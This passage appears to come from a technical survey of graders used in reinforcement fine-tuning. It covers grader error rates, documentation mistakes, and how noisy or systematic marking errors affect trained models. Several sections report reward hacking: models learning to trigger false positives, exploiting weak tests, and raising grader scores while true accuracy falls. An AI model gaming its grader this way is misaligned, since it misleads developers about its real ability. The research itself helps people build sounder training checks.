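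These numbers measure different things. Runloop found that ten prompts can be enough to change a model, and the platform accepts very small datasets. Greenblatt ran a job with 14 training questions and 6 validation questions, which took two hours, mostly to start and finish. But with only six validation questions, one answer can move the average by 17 points. A small training set may also leave out most of what the model has to learn. For example, twelve security questions about encryption are unlikely to teach a model to answer questions about staff background checks.

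### Mistakes in the examples

Developers often learn a format by copying an example, so a mistake in an official example can spread. OpenAI's example for scoring tool calls puts the expected function name in the `input` field and the model's output in the `reference` field, the reverse of the usual order. Microsoft's preview guide also reverses these fields in its examples of a string check and a text-similarity grader.

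The reversal is harmless in an exact comparison, because two texts match in either order. It matters if a developer copies the example and changes the operation to `like`, which returns 1 if the input contains the reference. The table shows the effect when the correct answer is FOXE3.

| Model's answer | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| "FOXE3" | 1 | 1 |
| "The gene is FOXE3" | 1 | 0 |
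| "FOX" | 0 | 1 |

If the fields are reversed, the grader rejects a correct sentence and accepts "FOX", the name of a whole family of genes. If the model sometimes gives only the family name, training will reinforce that answer.

The examples in Microsoft's preview guide also don't match. The sample row stores the answer as `final_answer`, while the sample string check looks for `reference_answer`. A developer who combined them would have a grader that referred to a missing field. In the guide's advice on writing graders, an instruction to run several responses through the grader model breaks off at "to ensure", and the rest of the sentence appears in the previous item.

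OpenAI's page calls the operation that checks whether two texts differ `ne` in the format and `neq` in the explanation below it. Microsoft's preview guide had the same discrepancy, but the company has since corrected it. OpenAI's page also includes a `pass_threshold` field without explaining it. In one example the threshold is 0.9, and the accompanying explanation implies that a name with a similarity of 0.8 earns partial credit, though a developer might take the threshold to mean that it earns nothing.

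Even the list of available grader models is uncertain. Microsoft's later page lists only GPT-4o and o3-mini, but in its April 2026 announcement, Microsoft recommends starting with GPT-4.1-nano and moving to larger GPT-4.1 models as the rubric stabilizes. The page's list may be out of date.

Advice from other people could add to the confusion. In October 2025, *Request example for multigrader with custom grader in Reinforcement fine tuning* (Su, 2025) reported that a Python grader worked on its own but failed inside a multigrader, and that the tutorial had no example of the combination. The failure may have occurred because Su's Python grader lacked the `name` field that appears in Microsoft's format. The two replies didn't mention the missing field and instead said that the grader needed `input` and `reference` fields, which Microsoft's documentation doesn't include for Python graders.

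One reply to Su offered sample code written as if the platform passed the grader two pieces of text. According to the documentation, the platform passes it two dictionaries, which are data structures that hold named values. The code would raise an error on every answer because it tries to split the first input into words, which Python can't do with a dictionary.

The grader would still be poor if that error were corrected. The code is supposed to measure the quality of a summary, but it gives half a point for mentioning "AI Foundry" and half a point for using fewer than 20 words, so the two-word answer "AI Foundry" would get full marks. The code also never uses the reference answer.

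### Deciding what a good answer is

Better documentation could have prevented most of these misunderstandings. For example, one sentence could explain that the reference answer belongs outside the messages. But defining a good answer precisely enough for a grader to identify it takes much more work, even for someone who understands the format.

Even if Nutas's dataset had been in the right format, the grader would have had to recognize a particular writer's voice. The accepted reply proposed criteria such as whether an essay reflected Nutas's style, but this only restates the problem. A rubric could list habits such as long sentences or frequent references to Kant, but the model might then overuse both. Bigio recommended DPO for matching a tone, because people find tone hard to score but can easily choose between two texts. Nutas also wanted factual accuracy, which could conflict with imitating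 the voice. If an essay by the real author contained a mistake, a faithful imitation might repeat it, and the developer would have to decide which criterion to prioritize.

Greenblatt understood the service well but still got disappointing results when he trained o4-mini to write jokes about topics in AI. Grader models scored each joke for humor and relevance to the topic, and the reward was the product of the two scores, with a penalty for jokes longer than 270 characters. The relevance prompt called for jokes that couldn't easily be adapted to another topic. For AI rights, the model wrote a long list of legal and philosophical references, including a laptop that "indicted my toaster for crimes against breakfast". Greenblatt suspected that the model wrote such lists because the grader scored them as highly relevant, and he admitted that the jokes weren't very funny. The reward had risen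 only slightly, and the run hadn't finished when he published the results.

Even in mathematics, checking an answer against a known solution can take more than exact matching. According to Lambert's analysis in Interconnects, when Meta tested Llama 3.1 on a set of mathematics problems, it added algebra software to its exact matching and used a language model to judge the more complicated expressions.

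Closely related tasks can differ in how hard they are to grade. *OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program* (Sha, 2024), a December post on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean, proposed using RFT both to prove statements written in Lean and to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. It didn't explain how a grader would score either task. Lean itself could grade the proofs, but not the translations, because it doesn't check whether a statement has the intended meaning. Comparing the model's translation with an expert's would help, but two correct translations can look quite different, and proving them equivalent may be a hard mathematical problem.

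## How often do graders mark answers wrongly?

Researchers measure how often a grader errs by taking a fixed set of answers, using a more reliable method to determine which are right, and counting the grader's mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it marks wrong.

Published figures often use a different denominator, which can make a grader look better or worse than it is. In a test from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, two graders marked 500 answers to MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi list its share of false positives as 33.6%, which is 168 divided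 by all 500 answers. But only wrong answers can be false positives, so the denominator should be the number of wrong answers. At least 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the language model's false-positive rate was at least 40%. Similarly, at least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were right, and its false-negative rate was at least 24%, not the 16.2% found by dividing by 500.

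### Rule-based graders

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on mathematics answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 answers and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The table shows the checkers' false-negative rates on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The last column comes from a fifth dataset, on subjects such as physics and finance.

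| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The verl checker, which mostly compares text, did worst on every dataset. All three checkers did much worse outside mathematics, where answers come in more varied forms.

At least 98% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. This figure, known as precision, depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong to begin with, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that were accepted. If 95 of 100 answers are right, and a checker accepts 84 of those and one of the five wrong ones, its precision is 99% but its false-positive rate is 20%. GPT-4o's labels also contain a few mistakes, so a difference between 98% and 100% precision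 means little.

A widely quoted figure of 38%, from *TinyV*, is the share of rejected answers that were later judged right, which isn't a false-negative rate either. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. A rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models re-marked these, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be right. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that the models had wrongly accepted only one.

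So 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The model gave about a million answers, so if most of those the checker accepted were right, it rejected roughly 10% of the right answers. Huang and colleagues found a similar rate for mathematics. The abstract of *TinyV* applies the 38% to all the model's responses, which may be why later papers quote it as an error rate.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. In Xin's audit, four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten reference answers, all of which were correct. Two of the four were the same Hugging Face library with different settings, and they gave different results on half of the answers. With the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the mistaken rejections. Another checker never marked a rewrite wrong, but it crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of them. A developer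 who looked only at the rewards might not distinguish these failures from mistaken rejections, which need a different fix.

### Grader models

The 168 false positives on MATH-500 fit a common view that language models are lenient graders. So do the tests described earlier, in which GPT-4o and other models accepted a single symbol as a correct answer, although such answers would be rare in an ordinary set. The evidence on ordinary answers is more mixed.

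Huang and colleagues gave small grader models the answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected, along with the reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from 2024, accepted about half of the right answers among them, and 84% of the answers it accepted were right. Roughly a sixth of the rejected answers were right, judging by the precision of a grader that guessed at random. If so, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only about 2% of the wrong answers. A smaller model, trained for grading by other researchers, accepted 86% of the right answers and about the same share of wrong ones as Qwen2.5-7B.

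These are hard cases for a grader because a program had already failed to match the right answers with their references. The low false-positive rates suggest that a grader model with a reference answer can be fairly strict. They are hard to reconcile with the false-positive rate of at least 40% on MATH-500, though differences in the model, the prompt or the answers could all have contributed to the gap.

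Small models can also be too strict on easy answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used alone on the four mathematics datasets, rejected between 22% and 28% of correct answers, at least twice as many as the Hugging Face checker did on any of them. Huang and colleagues say such models sometimes overthink simple comparisons.

Newer and much larger models can be stricter still. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell a correct financial statement from one with an error in it. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so they knew the right verdict for each statement. In one sample, 62 statements contained an error that a careful reader could find, and 43 were clean. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every one of the 43 clean statements as wrong. In a grader, that would be a false-negative rate of 100%. (*FinVerBench* calls it a false-positive rate,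 because there a "positive" is a statement flagged as wrong.)

Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, found all 62 errors and flagged no clean statement. Seven mostly newer models are unlikely to all lack the arithmetic for this task. *FinVerBench* calls the cause of the false alarms "epistemic, not arithmetic", which presumably means that the models misjudged what counts as evidence of an error. If so, a different prompt might change the result considerably. We also can't tell from only 43 clean statements of one kind how these models would grade other work.

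A rule-based program in the same test passed all the clean statements but missed any error that its rules didn't cover. This test reversed the usual pattern, in which rules reject too much and models accept too much. Rules that look for a match with a reference reject anything they don't recognize, but this program looked for known faults and passed everything else.

### Order, length, wording and chance

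Some grading errors have nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest recent measurement of these errors in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 models on about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The models chose the better of two answers, so the study gives no false-positive or false-negative rates.

The table shows six of the models. MT-Bench records which of two answers human experts preferred. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where one answer is objectively correct. The last column shows how often the model chose the answer in its favored position when given every MT-Bench pair in both orders. A model unaffected by the order would score 50%.

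| Grader model | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench | Choices for the favored position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 75% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 65% | 69% |

The order of the answers still affects some current models, though several hardly react to it. In RFT, this problem can arise when a grader compares answers with each other, but not when it scores each answer separately.

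The two agreement columns show that a grader's performance depends heavily on the task. GPT-4o agreed with the experts' preferences almost as often as the best model did, but where one answer was objectively correct, it did only moderately better than chance. This matters for Microsoft's customers, who can choose GPT-4o as a grader model. GPT-4o had no reference answer in this test and would probably do much better with one.

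Researchers have long worried that language models prefer longer answers, and studies from 2023 found large effects. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no relationship between length and choice in any of the 21 models (a correlation below 0.011). This is encouraging but slightly surprising, since longer answers are sometimes more complete and therefore better. The result comes from a single set of instructions for comparing two answers, so a grader with a rubric might still reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention what the rubric requires.

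The wording of the prompt also affects how accurately graders mark. *Rubricon* (2026) compares four grader models with expert marks on more than 3,400 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. Each model used two prompts, one written for the study and one from the benchmark that supplied the answers. The study's own prompt generally produced closer agreement with the experts, although the answers, criteria and models were the same.

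GPT-5 mini, the best of the four, was also consistent, with its verdicts over eight runs agreeing with each other on 97.2% of criteria. The total score can still vary between runs. If an answer has ten criteria and the changes are independent, there is about a 25% chance that at least one verdict will differ between two runs. Older models could be far less consistent. Norman and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

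A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 models. Repeated runs can reveal random errors but not errors the grader makes every time.

### When experts disagree

In open-ended work, the true label usually comes from experts, who often disagree. HealthBench is a large set of health consultations with physician-written criteria, such as whether a response recommends emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by 186 physicians on whether responses met such criteria. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a grader model.

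Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of these consultations for Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether a model's response met each criterion, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments. Two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

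The physicians agreed 75.6% of the time, and chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa was (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.51. This means they achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. A developer who required 90% agreement from a medical grader would be demanding more agreement than these physicians had with each other.

However, a grader that matches a second physician isn't necessarily as safe to train on as a panel of physicians. Different physicians probably make different mistakes, some of which cancel out over many answers. A single grader model may make the same mistake on every answer, which would push the model being trained in one direction.

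Some of the disagreement comes from the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares two groups of physicians on the same 5,750 responses. The hardest cases often involved plausible responses that omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care or what follow-up the patient needs. Suppose a criterion is "explains when to go to hospital", and the response advises going "if the pain becomes severe". One physician may accept this, while another may want particular symptoms. A better grader model can't settle that question unless the criterion is made more precise.

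The choice of grader model may also matter. HealthBench recommends GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) repeated its HealthBench grading with three strong models from different families, and states that researchers had not yet systematically studied how the grader affects HealthBench scores.

Norman and colleagues report that agreement of 79% to 85% on MT-Bench corresponded to kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and they conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates a grader's ability. But part of that gap probably arises because their agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. For a choice between two answers with 50% chance agreement, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

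### Faulty references and incomplete tests

A grader can compare answers perfectly and still mark them wrongly if the reference is wrong. Take the earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400, but suppose the dataset says 300. A string check will then reject 400 and accept 300. If 2% of references are wrong, the grader's overall accuracy may still be close to 98%, but on those questions it trains the model to give the wrong answer.

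Such mistakes occur even in well-known datasets. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which mark individual steps of mathematical reasoning. In a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors. In one experiment, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to use as deliberately bad training data, but 16.4% of them were actually right. The reference answers were incomplete, or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

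A code grader can accept a wrong program if a test is missing. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests for HumanEval lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%. For MBPP, the set of short Python exercises that Plesner and colleagues used, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. Researchers inspected those programs and found that only about half were wrong, so the longer set also made mistakes. Plesner and colleagues confirmed that the reference solutions passed all the tests in their experiment, but they caution that a limited number of tests can't prove a program correct for every input.

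Larger software tasks have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which a program searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure is the share of tasks with a gap in their tests, not the share of ordinary patches that are marked wrongly. Writing new tests with a language model didn't solve the problem, because 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

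A rubric can also be wrong for the setting where it is used. Hisada and colleagues compared criteria they had localized for Japan with a plain machine translation of the originals. The translated criteria could still refer to foreign emergency numbers, clinical guidelines or medicines, and so deny credit for good advice to a patient there. Where localization had changed a criterion, the grader's verdicts on the two versions differed 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when it marked the same material again. Yet the average scores of the 18 models tested hardly moved and their ranking stayed broadly similar, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed the problem.

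### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

A grader's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, depends on the answers it grades as well as the grader. Suppose a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The table shows how it performs on answers from a weak model and a stronger one.

| Answers that are right | Grader's accuracy | Accepted answers that are wrong |
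|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 56% |
| 80% | 90% | 7% |

The grader's error rates are the same in both rows. A developer who tested it on a strong model's answers would see 90% accuracy and might not expect more than half of the answers it rewards early in training to be wrong.

A grader can be right more than half the time and still be useless for training. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 59% on the sample from *FinVerBench* because it rejected all 105 statements, 62 of which were wrong. As a grader, it would have given every answer the same score, so the model being trained would have learned nothing.

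Errors also concentrate in certain kinds of answer. In Xin's audit, the checker with the numerical tolerance described earlier accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. It makes this error only when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, so the rate would be zero on a dataset of small sums and much higher on one of large counting problems. In *TinyV*, the share of mistaken rejections was above 50% for one source of problems, compared with 38.5% overall.

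Errors also tend to cluster on individual questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's mistakes were substantially correlated across eight answers to the same question. If the checker can't read the answer format a question calls for, it may reject every right answer to that question. An average error rate of 10% could therefore mean that nearly every group of answers contains a grading mistake, or that most groups contain none and a few are graded entirely wrongly.

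Training changes the answers that the grader scores. In one set of tests, the Hugging Face checker accepted on average 92% of right answers from two reasoning models, a clearly lower share than it accepted from weaker models. Huang and colleagues, who ran the tests, suggest that the stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers take forms that the checker's rules don't handle. The same could happen as a model improves during training, although a comparison between different models doesn't prove that it will.

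*TinyV* also measured a checker's errors during training. On average, about 20% of all sampled answers were right answers that the checker had rejected, compared with roughly 10% estimated from the full dataset. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. The researchers had selected questions that the 7-billion-parameter model appeared to get right only once in four attempts. If the same checker produced those pass rates, some questions would have looked difficult only because it kept rejecting right answers, and the selection would have concentrated those questions in the training set.

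## What do marking errors do to the trained model?

A grader that marks 10% of answers wrongly can produce a model that is wrong less than 10% of the time if the grader's errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of answers. But if the grader makes the same mistake every time, training can teach that mistake to the model.

### A simple model of random errors

Suppose a grader returns 1 for answers it accepts and 0 for answers it rejects. It accepts a wrong answer with probability *a*, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right answer with probability *b*, the false-negative rate. Suppose also that the errors are random, so the probability that it accepts an answer depends only on whether the answer is right.

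A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average, and a wrong answer earns *a*. The difference between them is:

*(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b*

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, right answers average 0.8, wrong answers average 0.1, and J is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the difference in reward between right and wrong answers drives learning.

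As the error rates rise, J shrinks and the push toward right answers weakens. When *a* + *b* = 1, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, so the model doesn't learn to favor right ones. A grader that tosses a coin has this effect, and so does one that accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If *a* + *b* is greater than 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones on average, and training makes the model worse.

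Unlike accuracy, J doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right. The earlier grader that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones was more accurate when grading a strong model than a weak one, but its J was 0.65 for both.

Training can work even when most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are right and that *a* and *b* are both 0.1. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right, and the grader accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong answers. Only 45 of the 140 rewarded answers, or about 32%, are right.

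The model still improves, because the grader rejects 855 wrong answers and only 5 right ones. In a large group, a right answer has an average advantage of about 2.19, and a wrong one has about −0.12. A wrong answer that gets a reward by luck will probably get nothing the next time the model gives it. As the model improves, a smaller share of the rewards goes to wrong answers, falling to 10% once half of the model's answers are right.

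All of this depends on the errors being random. Suppose the 95 accepted wrong answers are all the same wrong answer, and the grader accepts it every time. The error rates haven't changed, but this wrong answer now always scores 1, while right answers average 0.9. It is also almost twice as common as the right answer, so training would push the model toward it.

### How dividing by the standard deviation changes the picture

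GRPO divides each answer's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, σ. When rewards are 0 or 1, σ depends only on *q*, the share of answers the grader accepts:

*σ = √(q × (1 − q))*

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J ÷ σ. The sign of J still determines whether training helps or harms, but the strength of the push now depends on σ as well. The table gives the gap for four graders at different stages of training. The three imperfect graders all have a J of 0.8.

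| Answers that are right | Perfect grader | 20% false positives only | 20% false negatives only | 10% of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.87 | 4.08 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 4.08 | 1.87 | 2.31 |

When right answers are rare, false positives do much more damage than false negatives. Accepting 20% of the wrong answers adds many undeserved rewards, which raises σ and dilutes the few deserved ones, while rejecting 20% of the right answers removes only a few rewards. When nearly all the answers are right, false negatives do more damage. A developer whose model rarely succeeds should therefore worry more about false positives at first.

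Dividing by σ also makes an uninformative grader's updates as large as an accurate grader's. If a grader tosses a coin for each of four answers and happens to accept two, those two get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. A perfect grader would also give two 1s and two −1s if two answers were right. The random grader's updates should, however, cancel out over many steps.

### Does training follow the theory?

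Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict the whole course of training. In the simplest version of their theory, *w* is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, and it changes at this rate:

*change in w = −learning rate × (J ÷ σ) × w² × (1 − w)²*

J is the only part of the formula that can be negative. If J is positive, *w* falls toward zero, and a noisy grader eventually leads to the same result as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues describe this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Learning is also slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because *w* or 1 − *w* is then close to zero.

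The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They used unit tests to judge whether each program was right, then changed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows the results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
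|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the theory. The model improved even when the grader rejected 70% of its right answers, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. The collapse was surprisingly severe for a J of −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses, which the training software scored as 0 if they exceeded the length limit. That would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

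False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The formula for the gap predicts this for a model that starts at 12.8%, where the gap is about 1.56 for the grader with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. Rad and colleagues instead relate the result to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, with better results from a grader that has no false negatives.

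After 1,410 steps, the model whose grader had a J of 0.7 was still about two points behind the one with a perfect grader, so the experiment doesn't confirm the claim that noisy graders eventually lead to the same result. The model might have caught up with more training, but the experiment was too short to tell.

Many training runs also penalize the model for moving away from its reference copy. In those runs, the theory itself predicts that marking errors will cause a loss of accuracy that more training won't fix. The rewards push accuracy up while the penalty pulls it back toward its starting level, and the model settles where the two balance. A lower J weakens the push from the rewards, so the model settles at a lower accuracy.

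### How much random error can training tolerate?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues deliberately corrupted the test results used to train Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises. In their main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures in every test result for all 16 answers to a question. The table shows the average score late in training, measured with uncorrupted tests. The untrained model scored 0.487.

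| Chance of reversing a question's results | J | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

At marking error rates up to 20%, the observed loss was less than one point. But each figure is an average of only four to six runs, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50%, the results varied so much between runs that the average means little.

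With a 40% marking error rate, the model's best success rate on a single attempt in two runs was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% without errors. But it still solved 89.4% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, the same as without errors. The errors seem to have made the model less consistent without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

Reversing every mark in a group is a mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times its correct value. On average, training still pushes the model in the right direction as long as *p* is below 50%. If all 16 answers are right, reversing the marks does no harm, because the answers still have equal scores and their advantages stay at zero.

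Random errors on individual answers are more damaging. If all 16 answers to a question are right and each has a 10% chance of being rejected, there is an 81% chance that the grader rejects at least one. If it rejects exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87. A model that has mastered a question therefore keeps getting strong penalties for correct answers.

The experiments fit this explanation. With a 10% error rate, reversing the results of individual answers lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. GLM4 9B, a model from another family, showed a similar pattern. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting.

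Plesner and colleagues also tried Qwen3 8B on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its best score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct marking and to 60.3% when they reversed the marks in 30% of the groups. This is encouraging, but they ran each setting only once, and even correct marking produced only a small gain.

Their paper claims less than its title suggests. It doesn't claim to have found a safe error rate, or to show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. The researchers varied the two rates separately, but they applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. When errors are applied this way, swapping the two rates leaves the advantages essentially unchanged, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

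They also chose new errors each time the model returned to a question. If the grader reversed the marks on one pass, it would probably mark the question correctly on the next. Real graders often repeat their errors. A checker that can't read a fraction will reject it on every pass, and a wrong reference answer stays wrong until someone corrects it.

### When the grader repeats its mistakes

A wrong reference answer makes J negative for that question, however good the grader is overall. The grader always rejects the right answer, so *b* is 1, and it accepts any wrong answer that matches the reference, so *a* is above 0.

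The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang started with mathematics problems from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025). Shao and colleagues had paired each problem with a wrong answer written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and reported that training the same model on these answers brought it within five points of its score after training on right ones.

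About 16% of these supposedly wrong answers were right. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, algebra software and manual checks to remove them, which left 12,769 problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers.

The model trained on wrong reference answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and lower by a similar amount on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. It therefore seems to have learned how to present an answer but little or no mathematics.

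The model also became less versatile. When Zhu and Kang gave it several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training, by up to 6.1 points. Yet its average training reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with right ones, because the wrong references were its own mistakes and it could match them easily. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the worse run was going better.

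The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. "Destructive" is a fair word for a dataset in which every answer is wrong, but this experiment suggests that occasional mistakes cause a modest loss, not much greater than the losses Plesner and colleagues observed.

Some real datasets contain many errors. In the sample of database-query tasks mentioned earlier, 62% had errors. Zhu and Kang corrected these and then trained five models on each version of the 600 tasks. Models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one. This result is more relevant to ordinary practice than the mathematics experiment because people had made these errors by accident.

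Repeated mistakes don't always do this much damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with Python exercises whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Wrong programs probably pass weak tests for different reasons on different exercises, so the model has no general bad habit to learn.

Repeated false negatives do moderate harm to the trained model. *TinyV* used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and average accuracy after training rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. The checker's mistaken rejections had slowed early learning and lowered final accuracy.

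*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* shows that a model can get worse even when the grader's error rates are acceptable in theory. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a grader that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in unusual ones, such as decimals. J was 0.75 for ordinary formats and 0.35 for unusual ones, so the simple theory predicts improvement. Instead, the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. It isn't clear which feature of these errors caused the fall.

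The same researchers also compared a rule-based checker with a language model as the grader. The rule-based checker gave better average results for all four models they trained. The language model's grading errors affected two of these models differently. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7% with the language model as grader, although it improved with the rule-based checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with both, from 25.2% to 29.6% with the language model and to about 40% with the rule-based checker.

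Grading errors can also damage skills the training wasn't meant to change, and a developer who tests only the trained skill would miss the damage. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after the model was trained on mathematics with noisy rewards.

### Why do the studies disagree?

*Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's survey, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. Repeated errors that the model can't exploit usually reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. False positives that the model can learn to trigger are the most dangerous, such as when a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. Even a rare error of this kind can ruin a run, because training makes it more common.

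Much of the apparent conflict between "good enough" and "destructive" comes from testing different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues mostly tested random errors that changed from one pass to the next. Zhu and Kang tested wrong references that agreed with the model's own mistakes, which is close to the worst case for a fixed dataset.

In Plesner and colleagues' run with the 4-billion-parameter grader described earlier, the true score peaked early and then fell from 0.704 to 0.652, while the grader's scores kept rising. The grader accepted over 90% of the right programs but also many wrong ones. This pattern is consistent with the trained model learning to exploit the grader, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

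The length and settings of a run matter too. Gupta and Joshi describe work by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. Those runs had a fixed length, penalized the model for moving away from its reference copy, and left out clipping, which limits how far one batch can change the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points. The training method may therefore have caused some of the loss that seemed to come from the grader.

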